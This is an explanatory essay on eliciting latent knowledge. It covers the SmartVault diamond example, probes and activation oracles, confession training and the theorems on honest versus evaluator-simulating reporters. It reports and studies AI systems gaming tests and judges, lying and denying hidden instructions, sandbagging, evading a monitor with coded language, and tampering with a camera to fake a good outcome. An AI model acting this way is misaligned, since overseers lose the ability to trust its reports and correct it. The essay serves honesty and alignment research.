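# Can honesty methods that rely on known answers extend to AI concepts humans cannot judge?

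## The question and the ideas behind it

Developers want an AI system to tell people what it knows. When people can find the right answer themselves, they can train and test for this directly by comparing the AI's answers with the correct ones and adjusting the system until they match. Researchers use the term "ground truth" for a correct answer that is available independently of the AI. People have no ground truth for many questions. An AI may know facts that people cannot check, and it may come to think in concepts that no person has. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report honestly what it knows, including what people cannot check. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue goals people endorse.

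Suppose an AI has learned to run through mazes toward a piece of cheese, and its internal state represents where the cheese is. Researchers can train a reporter to give the cheese's position. A reporter is a second model, or an added part of the first, that turns this internal state into answers for people. Because the researchers put the cheese there, they can mark every answer right or wrong. The cheese's position is a known-answer variable, a feature of the world whose value people can check.

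That procedure does not by itself extend to a variable that people cannot evaluate. Without right answers to compare against, researchers can neither train the reporter on such a variable nor check whether it reads the variable correctly. This matters because a very capable AI would probably work with ideas foreign to humanity. At some point, a human or artificial mind has to grasp those ideas and use their power for ends that people like, and success with cheese does not solve that part of alignment.

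Defenders of the method can fairly reply that honesty may be simple to learn. The rule "report what is represented here" could be the same for the cheese as for something nobody can check, so a reporter that had learned the rule would apply it to both. The reporter also wouldn't need to be as capable as the AI it reads, since it could use the AI's ideas without having to discover them. But to report an unfamiliar idea, the reporter has to follow the AI's thinking at the AI's own level and then explain it to people who lack the idea. That takes a good deal of general intelligence, and aiming such a capable system at even a simple goal looks much like the original alignment problem. Also, if people delete every thought the reporter flags as dangerous, the thoughts that remain will tend to be those the reporter misreads.

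The maze argument shows only that checked answers are not enough by themselves to establish that unchecked ones can be trusted. It leaves open whether honesty learned on checkable questions spreads to the rest, which experiments can at least partly test.

### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave the problem its name and its standard example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In the example, an AI runs a building called the SmartVault, whose many sensors and actuators protect a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot follow what all the actuators do.

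The system is built around a predictor, which takes the camera's recent footage and a possible sequence of actions and outputs the video the camera would show if those actions were taken. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted video scores best. Some action sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow, but this seems not to matter as long as the outcome looks right.

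The score depends only on the video, so a plan that lets a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake can score as well as one that stops the thief. So can a plan that makes the camera show a diamond whatever happens in the room. More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour having many independent sensors. But they don't rely on them, partly because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat them all, and partly because the owner would then be adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself.

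Christiano and colleagues observe that to forecast correctly what a tampered camera will show, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its computation, so it contains information that the owner lacks. They propose attaching a reporter that shares the predictor's computation and asking it, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter honestly answers no, the owner can reject the plan without knowing how the theft would have worked.

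As in the maze, the obvious way to train this reporter is to have people label scenes simple enough that they are confident about what happened, and hope the reporter answers honestly in scenes too complicated to label. They want a direct translator, which answers from what the predictor represents, but they may get a human simulator, which gives the answer a person watching the video would believe.

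### Latent variables, truthfulness and honesty

Whether a variable is latent depends on the agent. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a variable latent for an agent when the agent does not directly observe it when making a decision. In ELK, they point out, the relevant agent is the one asking the questions. The AI may observe the variable or may have to infer it.

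Their examples show two ways an AI can come to know more than the person questioning it. The AI may have better access to the thing in question. Neptune, for example, was latent for the astronomers who inferred its existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in September 1846 and corrected its calculated position by one degree. The AI may also infer more from the same evidence. A drone may stream its laser range measurements to a human operator who sees every point but cannot interpret the data, while the drone's software infers the shapes and distances of the objects around it.

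Friedl and colleagues also describe a weather reporter, an AI that answers questions from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Neither the AI nor its developers have a measurement of sunshine, but the AI can guess it fairly well because sunshine influences the other readings. The developers can reward correct answers about rainfall, but they cannot make the reward depend directly on sunshine because they do not know its value. The same restriction applies to training with any latent variable.

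The weather reporter also helps to keep two standards for an answer apart. For a question about some variable Y, Friedl and colleagues define the answer y as truthful if and only if Y = y in the world. They define it as honest if and only if y is the value the AI itself considers most probable:

Pr(Y = y | what the AI observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the AI observes), for every possible value ŷ,

where Pr stands for probability in the AI's own model of the world. Suppose the wind gauge jams at zero and the AI has no inkling of it. Its answer "no wind" is honest and false. If instead the AI takes rain to be most likely, answers "dry", and the day turns out dry, the answer is truthful and dishonest. An AI with limited knowledge can always be honest. It cannot always be truthful.

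Friedl and colleagues prove, however, that in suitable environments, if an AI is capable enough and in a position to guess Y correctly, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. This gives some support for rewarding true answers in the hope of getting an honest system, but developers can reward true answers only when they know them.

Researchers who test language models make much the same distinction. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes and is made with the intent that the listener accept it as true, so a model can be inaccurate but honest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise separates dishonesty, where a system asserts something contrary to what it internally "believes", from incompetence, where it fails to form accurate beliefs.

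All these definitions presuppose that a system has something like beliefs and that researchers can find out what they are. Researchers can sometimes do this by examining a model's internal workings. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where they have no insight into what a model takes to be true. The owner of the diamond cannot see whether it is there, so he cannot test the reporter for truthfulness. He may also be unable to see what the predictor takes to be true, in which case he cannot test the reporter for honesty either.

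### Hidden facts, learnable concepts and alien concepts

People may be unable to check an AI's answer for quite different reasons, and what would help depends on the reason.

A hidden fact is a fact stated in concepts people share, but whose truth they cannot check in the case at hand. In the missing diamond example, everyone understands what it means for a diamond to be in a room. The owner has been cut off from the evidence, but an honest answer from the AI would reveal that the diamond is gone. In the online discussion of ARC's announcement of the report, Cotra explained that the problem still covers a robber who uses technology beyond human comprehension, provided that people can understand the outcome.

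A learnable concept is one that people lack now but could acquire with effort or good teaching. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that attributes influenza to viruses while its human overseers attribute it to miasma, or bad air. The overseers could not learn what a virus is by inspecting a sickroom, but people did later learn the concept, and a patient teacher could have taught it to them sooner.

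The same example shows how useful a reporter might be without teaching the overseers any new concepts. If ten guests fall ill after a party in the way that people attribute to miasma, Christiano and colleagues would want the reporter to report that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that the word describes. If a poisoner made the guests ill, they would want it to report that there was no miasma, even though the overseers might well have inferred some. These answers are useful, but they leave the overseers without the idea of a virus and whatever they could have done with it.

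An alien concept is one that the AI uses and that has no adequate human counterpart even after such effort. We can only describe such a concept from outside. Christiano and colleagues suggest an AI that makes long-range predictions about society from principles concerning memes, the units in which ideas spread, without any reference to what individual people want or believe. If nobody could master those principles even after years of study, people could watch the predictions come true without understanding what the AI was tracking. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier cases, where a person might not recognise the AI's internal structures as abstractions at all. They think it possible that large language models already do some of their thinking this way, and equally possible that the models mostly use human concepts that researchers have yet to locate.

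A single event can involve more than one of these. Christiano and colleagues describe an attack on the vault that corrupts a computer's memory through a physical effect that no human knows about, which occurs in transistors. The diamond's disappearance is a hidden fact. The physics behind the attack is a learnable concept if people could come to understand it, and an alien one otherwise. Nobody can be sure which it is until somebody tries to teach it, and a failed attempt may only mean that the teaching was poor.

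The definition of honesty given above fits the hidden fact best. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI's model contains the same variables as the world it describes, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them in a language shared with the developers. They acknowledge that this sets aside ontology mismatch, in which the AI's concepts and the human's do not correspond one to one. The assumption fails for an alien concept because the overseers have no word for the variable, so they cannot ask the AI about it.

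Christiano and colleagues restrict themselves in a similar way. They aim for what they call narrow elicitation, which means getting answers to questions that already mean something to people and whose right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what was happening. They exclude explaining novel concepts, and they accept that important things may happen that people have no way even to ask about. With a complete solution to ELK as they pose it, the owner would learn about the diamond but might learn nothing about the transistors.

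### Reporting an idea and using it well

People who hope to make AI safe through honesty often want the AI to report its novel ideas honestly and want those ideas to serve ends that people endorse, but achieving one of these goals does not guarantee the other.

Suppose the AI that predicts society from its principles about memes is perfectly honest. It reports that a certain campaign will change what most people care about, and that it intends to run the campaign. The report is accurate, but the plan may be dreadful. People can veto it and every plan after it, but vetoes don't make the AI look for better plans. If its search is aimed at the wrong things, honest reports let people reject every plan, which leaves them safe but with an AI that is no use to them.

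People can also benefit from an AI's concept without receiving an honest report of it. For example, an AI might use a concept that it cannot explain to anyone to design a medicine that works. The patients' only reason to trust the next medicine would be that the last one worked.

The two demands are connected, since people who want to steer an AI need to know what its plans will bring about. Christiano and colleagues argue that narrow answers may be enough for safety, because if people can reliably learn whether they are still safe and free to grow wiser, they can leave the harder questions to their later selves. They do not claim that narrow answers would let anyone today judge a distant future. For instance, people might need concepts and clarity they do not yet have to decide whether some alien form of life matters morally.

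### Why forbidding unfamiliar ideas has a price

Much of the reason for wanting a powerful AI is to understand things people have not. Building only AIs that think in human concepts might avoid the problem of concepts humans cannot judge, and those AIs could work faster and more cheaply than people, but they would miss discoveries that require new concepts.

An AI that explains its results can also be more expensive to train than one that only produces them. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, the AI that predicts the shapes proteins fold into, with a model that can break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They find it very plausible that the explaining model would be significantly more expensive to train. A laboratory that refused every prediction it could not explain would then fall behind one that used such predictions. They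 make the same point about the vault. People could decline to build systems that choose incomprehensible plans by their predicted consequences, but if such systems turn out to be very effective, there may be strong incentives for someone to build them anyway. This is a conjecture about incentives and technology, and a ban would be far easier to bear if explanations were cheap to produce.

A ban would also need enforcing. Someone would have to detect when an AI was relying on a forbidden kind of idea, perhaps one hidden by familiar words. That would require much the same ability to read the AI's thinking, and the ban was attractive because people don't have that ability.

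Milder restrictions look more promising. Nobody can explain every move of a strong chess program, but this causes little worry because the program affects only the game. Christiano and colleagues mention the related hope that developers might need opaque models only for well-scoped subjects. They set it aside because they want a method that works even in the worst case, where AI systems quickly develop broad, useful models of the world that humans cannot understand. They also mention people who expect to manage with weaker AIs, trained on tasks that break down into steps a person can follow, and to use those AIs to help find a better approach. Either course would mean giving up some of what a broader or stronger system could do, and developers would have to hope that their competitors did the same.

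## Training and testing honest reports where the answers are known

Each layer of a neural network produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. If a network that runs mazes represents where the cheese is, that information must be somewhere in those numbers. The simplest tool for extracting it is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from the activations.

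### A probe for the maze

Suppose researchers want to tell from the activations alone whether the cheese is in the left half of the maze. They run the network on several thousand mazes and record one layer's activations for each maze as a vector h. They attach a label y, which is 1 if the cheese is on the left and 0 if it isn't. Then they fit the formula

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

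Here w holds one weight for each activation and b is a single number. The sigmoid maps w·h + b to a number between 0 and 1, so p can serve as a probability. If w·h + b is 2 for some maze, the probe gives an 88% chance that the cheese is on the left. Fitting means adjusting w and b to minimize the sum of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over all the mazes. A maze adds almost nothing to this sum if the probe assigns a probability near 1 to the correct side, and a great deal if it assigns a probability near 1 to the wrong side.

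Nobody knows in advance which layer represents the information most clearly, so the researchers fit a probe at every layer and compare the probes on a second set of mazes. They use the same set to choose a threshold, the value of p above which they read the answer as "left". They then score the best probe on a third set, which they didn't use for fitting or choosing, because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise the mazes it was fitted on.

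Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, did much the same for walls. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on mazes written as text, with a shuffled list of connected squares followed by a start and a target. They then fitted a separate linear probe for every layer, square and direction, and counted a wall as present whenever the probe's weighted sum of the activations exceeded 0.5. They took all the activations from one point in the text, just before the network begins to write its path. In their best model, the probes worked best at layer 2. They could redraw whole mazes from the activations at that point and, because they had the original maps, mark which walls the probes had detected, missed or wrongly reported.

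An accurate probe shows that the network's activations contain the information, but the network may not be using it. On one type of maze, the same model reached its target 99.2% of the time, yet only 84.0% of its paths respected the walls. To test whether a network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and watch what the network does. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) did this with a network that had learned to find cheese. The researchers looked at pictures of 128 grids of activations about halfway through the network and found 11 that tracked the cheese's position. They then replaced those 11 grids with copies recorded in other mazes. The network's preferred move at a key junction changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was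 in the same place. The network was therefore using these grids mostly, but not only, for the position of the cheese. For the text mazes, according to the review in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies and colleagues, 2024) showed that transformers build internal models of the maze that have a causal role.

Researchers in this work use ground truth to fit the weights, choose the layer and threshold, measure accuracy, and notice particular failures. Accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline. Mini and colleagues used the same sigmoid formula, with three distances in the maze in place of activations, to predict whether their network would reach the cheese. The formula was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "reaches the cheese". The network had trained only on mazes with the cheese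 near the top right corner, and in some new mazes it ran to that corner instead of the cheese, which anyone who could see the cheese would recognize as a mistake.

Without the labels, researchers have the recorded activations and the formula but no basis for choosing w and b, because any values give a probability for each maze. The wall probes cannot help them find the cheese either, because each set of weights predicts only what it was fitted to predict.

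### A second model that answers questions about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built a reporter that takes any question in ordinary language. They fine-tuned a copy of a language model, which means that they trained it further, so that it would accept activations as part of its prompt. The prompt contains a row of placeholders and then a question, such as whether a text is positive in tone. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds a vector v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

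h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

This makes the added vector exactly as long as h, so vectors from different layers arrive at a comparable size.

The training set has about a million examples. About 64,000 are questions about instructions the model has received, such as to talk like a pirate. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions made from seven existing datasets, one of which consists of true and false statements. In the remaining 600,000, the oracle has to predict the words just before or just after the place where the activations came from. Anthropic, which took part in the work, notes in its summary, *Activation Oracles*, that this last task needs no labeling by hand. The text itself supplies the right answer in every case.

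Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on questions unlike these. Other researchers had trained twenty models to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. On models that follow a secret coded instruction, it scored 59% against 52%. The researchers also fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 invented people and gave the oracle the activations from a prompt that contained only a name. When asked for details such as the person's favourite food, the oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training. The oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These scores are low, but the answers appear nowhere in the prompt, so the oracles must have been getting some information from the activations.

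Known answers also helped the researchers tune the method. For each secret-keeping test, they wrote two versions of the question and used a separate set of prompts to pick the better one. The learning rate, which sets the size of the steps in training, also affected accuracy. An oracle trained only on the questions about instructions scored 91% on one test with the best learning rate and 65% with the second best. Results with the full training mixture were much less sensitive to this setting. Without an answer key, the researchers could not have told the 91% oracle from the 65% one by reading their replies.

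The oracle also does not indicate when it is guessing. Karvonen and colleagues did not train it to express uncertainty, and they found that it often answers even when its confidence is low.

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the published oracles on tasks related to safety. In one batch, 49.4% of the answers were vague or generic. Another test used 54 neutral snippets, such as "No, because it's a", which the model had written both for complete problems and for problems with a crucial measurement missing. The words were identical, so only the model's internal state could differ. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never correctly identified what was missing. Jakkli and colleagues suspect that it often reconstructs the nearby text and answers from that. When they asked it to predict the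 results of sums, 10 and 12 appeared in its answers to every problem, including one whose answer was −8369. The oracle did better when the researchers nudged a model's activations slightly toward talking like a pirate, detecting the change before it was visible in the text.

Some of the bad results come from the choice of threshold. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that the oracles tend to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions regardless of the activations. On a task of detecting whether a model was flattering its user, the original oracle got 50% right, the same as guessing. Yet its internal score for "Yes" was usually higher when "Yes" was correct. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.83, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. A better threshold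 would have corrected many of the answers, but finding it would have required labelled cases. The threshold doesn't explain all of the earlier criticism, since Jakkli and colleagues had reported an AUC of only 0.60 on their own test for flattery.

Bauer and colleagues also improved the training, raising the score on their new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 means chance. The largest single gain came from better question-and-answer data. The oracles still frequently invent details. Oracles trained further for particular narrow tasks did no better than simple linear probes, so an oracle may offer little extra where labels for the exact question are available. Its advantage lies in open questions, for which Bauer and colleagues expect Natural Language Autoencoders, a method that needs no labelled answers, to provide better pre-training.

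Bauer and colleagues also tested a check that people can run without knowing the answer. They asked the oracle for the secret word ten times and kept only cases in which at least eight replies agreed. This kept 19.4% of the cases, and the oracle was right in 94.3% of those, compared with 46.6% overall. But consistent replies can still be wrong, since an oracle that answered 10 to every sum would always agree with itself. The researchers learned that agreement was a good sign here because they had the list of secret words.

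People can do more with an oracle than with a probe when they have no labels. They can still train it on the word-prediction task, and the trained oracle will answer questions about anything they can put into words. But people who don't know the answers may find an invented reply as convincing as a correct one.

### Training a model to report on itself

The reporter can also be the model itself. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an approach they are developing at OpenAI. After the model gives its main answer, it is asked for a second output, the confession, which lists what a good answer should have achieved and whether the answer achieved it. Another AI model judges the confession and rewards it only for honesty. The model keeps whatever reward its main answer earned, even if it cheated.

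Barak and colleagues expect training to favor honest confessions because honesty is usually easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so that fooling the tests earns more reward on average. In the confession, a false claim of innocence might also fool the judge half the time. But a model that cheated can describe exactly how it did so, and if that admission convinces the judge more than half the time, honesty earns more reward.

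The researchers tested confession training with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and it learned to put "(12)" after a sentence whether or not it had twelve words. As training went on, the judge grew worse at spotting failures in the main answers. But the confessions, which the same judge graded, became more accurate until they were nearly always right. This is encouraging, since the judge needed no correct labels. The researchers could tell that the confessions were improving because the words in a sentence can be counted.

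Barak and colleagues also relied on known answers in their wider tests. For each test, they told a separate judge which bad behaviour to look for and compared the confessions with what the model had done. After training, the model was more likely to admit a failure plainly where it might earlier have said it was unsure, which could come from greater thoroughness as well as greater honesty. Results appeared to get worse on one test, which concerned deliberately poor performance. When the researchers read the individual cases, they found that most were borderline, because the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to avoid a bad consequence. They could discover this only because they knew what to look for, and they warn that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about and leave out what nobody thought to ask.

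Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, compared many methods at Anthropic without letting any of them use labels from the test situations. The methods could use unrelated material, such as conversations in which a car adviser has orders to play down brake faults and then admits it. The pipeline that produced these conversations had also written the orders, so it was clear what an honest admission had to contain. Training on such material raised the average honesty rate across five test situations from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. For detecting lies, asking the model whether its own statements were false gave an average AUC of 0.82, and the best method reached 0.88. The researchers dropped probes for truth because they did badly in early trials. A later study from Anthropic's fellowship programme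 also found cases in which specially trained detectors barely beat simple prompting.

One of the five situations closely resembles a hidden fact. The researchers trained a model to obey instructions written in a cipher that shifts each letter by 19 places, and to deny knowing of any such instructions. An overseer who can't read the cipher can't tell whether the denial is honest. The judge that scored the model could, because the researchers had given it the decoded text. The honesty training used no labels from this situation, but scoring the model depended entirely on them.

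Scoring honesty also requires knowing what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* criticises many earlier honesty tests for measuring only accuracy. On its own test, larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Wang and colleagues checked for belief by, among other things, asking the same question without the pressure to lie. If the model then answered correctly, they concluded that it had known the answer all along. Checking for belief worked less well with a model they had trained to fail at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. When they had it continue the conversation, it said it had made a mistake after 77% of its wrong solutions, but also after 40% of its correct ones. Wang and colleagues write that they could not always be confident in their labels, even in these artificial situations.

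In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to lie. In most families, they found only limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. Their example is a model that has learned to say the sky is green. The model is lying if it still believes the sky is blue, but it may have come to believe the sky is green, or it may produce the sentence as a reflex. A lie detector that doesn't flag the sentence is wrong in the first case and right in the other two. Not knowing which case applies makes earlier results, good and bad, hard to interpret. Cooney and colleagues built 13 new models whose hidden beliefs they could verify from the models' written reasoning.

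If people have neither the facts about a question nor a record of what the model believes, they can still train the model on honest answers to other questions and then ask it this one. They can also compare its answers under different conditions. A contradiction would show that something had changed between the two answers, but not which one was honest or whether either was dishonest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a Google DeepMind paper, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) show that a prompt that seems to make a model lie sometimes appears to change its beliefs instead.

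### Losing the labels and losing the test

Suppose two teams apply Anthropic's honesty training to the model with the cipher, using the same data and no labelled examples from that situation. They end up with the same model, which gives the same answers. One team can read the cipher after training is over, so it can count the honest answers, discard a version that performs badly, and try again. The other team can't read the cipher, so it has no way to check the answers.

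Researchers have found many ways to work without training labels. *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), for instance, measures how much a model's internal representation of a question shifts when researchers rephrase the question, translate it or change its context. They calculate this stability without looking at any answer. On altered versions of questions that one model had originally answered correctly, the model was right 83.8% of the time where its representations were stable and 66.3% where they were not. The researchers still needed known answers to show that stability is related to correctness.

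Smith and colleagues argue that for strategic deception, in which an AI systematically tries to create a false belief to get some result, researchers lack the confidently labelled examples that a test would require. They discuss a model that learned to assess loan applications from data biased against certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the model's summaries. The model began describing the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have been planning to get around the monitor, or it may simply have acquired a habit that earned reward. The facts about the applicants and the text of the summaries do not show which, so nobody can yet say whether a detector that flagged the model would be right.

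Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple cases could still generalise to harder ones, as has often happened in machine learning. But to find out whether it had, researchers would need some harder cases with labels they could trust. If they have no labels for training, they have to train the method on something else. If they also have none for testing, they can't tell whether it works.

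## Why correct answers in training do not settle the answers beyond them

Quite different reporters can answer every checkable question correctly, so correct answers in training do not show that a reporter will answer the rest honestly. Developers may hope that it will, and Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first sight, since the most natural way to answer questions may be to translate the predictor's understanding into human language.

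### Two reporters with the same marks

To compare the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues assume that the SmartVault's predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram whose nodes stand for features of the world and whose arrows show which features depend on which. The predictor fills in the nodes for the camera's recent footage and the planned actions, computes probabilities for the values of the other nodes, and uses them to predict a video. The person who watches the video reasons with a different net. Real AI systems are messier, but a method that fails in this simple case is unlikely to be safe for them.

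The direct translator turns the values of the predictor's nodes into values for the person's nodes. For example, the predictor might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The person might have one node for the diamond, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The translator finds the points where the diamond is and selects the value that matches their location. The human simulator infers what the person would conclude from only the footage, the actions and the predicted video.

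If a robber walks out with the diamond in full view, both reporters answer that it is gone. If he leaves a perfect fake in its place, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator that it is safe. Their answers differ only where the person would be wrong. If developers train only on scenes that people judge correctly, both reporters have the same training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.

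Bayes' rule shows how little the training answers can then do to separate them:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the reporter is a translator, divided by its probability if the reporter is a simulator. Suppose the reporter answers 1,000 correctly labelled training questions and gets every one right. Either kind of reporter would certainly do this, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 1 = 1. Someone who started with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the translator would still have those odds, even after another million questions of the same kind. The 1,000 answers do rule out many other reporters, such as one that guesses yes or no at random, which would have a 1 in 2^1000 chance of getting them all right.

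The prior odds stand for whatever makes training produce one reporter rather than the other when both fit the data, since training does not literally apply Bayes' rule.

Mistakes in the labels make things worse. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language account of the problem, points out that perfect labels leave the translator and the simulator tied, while a single wrong label means that only the simulator fits every example. Suppose the odds favor the translator 3 to 1, and each reporter's rule predicts a label with 99.9% confidence, leaving 0.1% for slips. If a person mislabels one scene in a way that a good model of the person would have predicted, the simulator gave that label a probability of 0.999 and the translator gave it 0.001. The odds shift by a factor of 999, to 333 to 1 for the simulator.

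Evidence for the translator would have to come from questions that people would get wrong but the developers have labeled correctly. Christiano and colleagues suggest getting these from a trusted person who operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the scene herself. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and uses 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the question wrong.

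However, a reporter could simulate a more careful observer who checks for all one hundred weaknesses. This reporter would match the operator's labels as well as the translator does, so the likelihood ratio would again be 1. It would still miss an attack that depended on physics no human knows, such as the one on the vault's transistors. Better labels enlarge the set of questions a reporter has to answer correctly, but leave its answers to other questions in doubt.

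### What the theorems prove

Friedl and colleagues turn this argument into theorems using causal influence diagrams, in which circles stand for features of the world, squares for an agent's decisions, and diamonds for the score the agent is trained to maximise. Arrows into a square show what information the agent has when it makes that decision.

The diagram of the weather reporter has three circles for the measurements, each with an arrow to a square D, the answer. The question Q also has an arrow to D. Another circle, Y, stands for sunshine, which nobody measures, and has an arrow to each of the three measurements. The score U is 1 if D correctly gives the requested measurement and 0 otherwise, so the diagram has no arrow from Y to U.

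The diagrams can also represent a change of conditions. Temperature readings might average 10°C with a standard deviation of 5°C in the original reports, and 20°C with a standard deviation of 4°C in reports from a hotter country. An agent is "robustly capable" if it adapts to every such change by giving the answers with the highest expected score. For example, if its score depends on the real wind and it learns that the wind gauge has jammed at zero, it stops repeating the gauge's reading and infers the wind from the other measurements.

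Friedl and colleagues use one diagram for the world as it is and another for the world as the agent believes it to be. An answer is truthful if it agrees with the first diagram and honest if it agrees with the second. Their example is a football referee who judges offside from his linesmen's reports. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time but wrong today, the referee who trusts them is honest but mistaken, and nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes that someone has bribed them, so he honestly overrules a correct report.

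Theorem 4.1 covers agents with neither problem and shows that, if they are capable enough, their honest answers are exactly the true ones. It requires that the agent's observations determine Y, so that an accurate model would give the true value a probability of 1. Richens and Everitt had shown that an agent's model of the world approaches the true one as its score approaches the best possible under all changes of conditions. At some level of capability, the error in its probabilities for Y falls below one half, which makes the true value its best guess. The proof covers almost all diagrams with one decision and one score, provided that the answer affects only the score and that the best way of answering depends on conditions.

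The other theorems are about the evaluator, the person or mechanism that decides which answers count as true. Friedl and colleagues illustrate them with an AI that predicts whether code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, and the AI scores 1 whenever its answer D matches the engineer's verdict E.

Theorem 5.1 applies if the engineer makes learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, given the information the AI has, its best guess about the engineer's verdict on a question differs from its best guess about the truth. Suppose he approves every program that fails only when given an empty list. A capable AI can learn this, and it scores better by answering "correct" for such programs. Every robustly capable agent therefore simulates the evaluator and is dishonest on these questions. Random slips do not have this effect, because if the engineer presses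 the wrong button one time in twenty, the truth is still the best prediction of what he will press.

Theorem 5.2 deals with an engineer who makes no mistakes in training but would make some outside it, for example on programs written to hide subtle failures. Friedl and colleagues compare the goal of giving the true answer with the goal of giving the answer the engineer would give. The same answers are best for both goals on the training examples, but on the deceptive programs the best answer for one goal is wrong for the other. An agent that pursues the engineer's approval is therefore robustly capable throughout training and dishonest afterwards. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce this one.

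### How much follows from the impossibility

Theorem 5.2 shows only that such training may produce a simulator. The theorem would hold whether a training method did so once in a billion runs or every time. Friedl and colleagues prove that developers cannot be certain of getting an honest agent, but they do not estimate how likely a dishonest one is.

The argument also depends heavily on its definition of "indifferent". A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Once the simulator is shown to be among the agents that do perfectly in training, it follows almost immediately that an indifferent strategy might produce it. The theorem therefore gives little information about any particular training method until we know whether that method is indifferent.

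In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues state the result more broadly, ruling out certainty for any feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour. But a method that takes all its feedback from behaviour can still favour some agents over others because of how it adjusts the network. If developers knew that their method reliably favoured the translator, the theorem's condition would not hold.

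Friedl and colleagues explain why the methods economists use to get people to report honestly what only they know do not solve the problem for AI. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, for example, a bidder does best to bid what the object is worth to him. But the auctioneer takes the bidder's goals as given and rewards him immediately with the object. AI developers are shaping the system's goals, and they want honest answers later, when nobody will be rewarding the system.

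### Penalties that might favour the translator

If both reporters fit the training data, developers could add a loss penalty that falls more heavily on the simulator. Christiano and colleagues consider several such penalties and look for a counterexample to each, a conceivable situation in which training would still produce the wrong reporter. They reject a method after a single counterexample, however unlikely, because they are planning for the worst case.

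The simplest penalty is on complexity. It should favour the translator if a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to the person's is simpler than the complete model of human reasoning that the simulator needs. But the dictionary can become very large. If the predictor represents the world as physical fields, the translator has to convert fields to atoms, atoms to molecules and molecules to solid bodies before it can count the people in a room. The simulator needs none of these steps, since its complexity depends only on the person's model.

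Christiano and colleagues work through an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change by simple rules. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 and think in terms of objects that drift across the grid or flicker. To find an object, the translator needs its exact pattern of cells, so an object with twice as many cells needs a description twice as long. The rules people use to predict the object's behaviour grow more slowly with its size, so for large enough objects the simulator is simpler than the translator.

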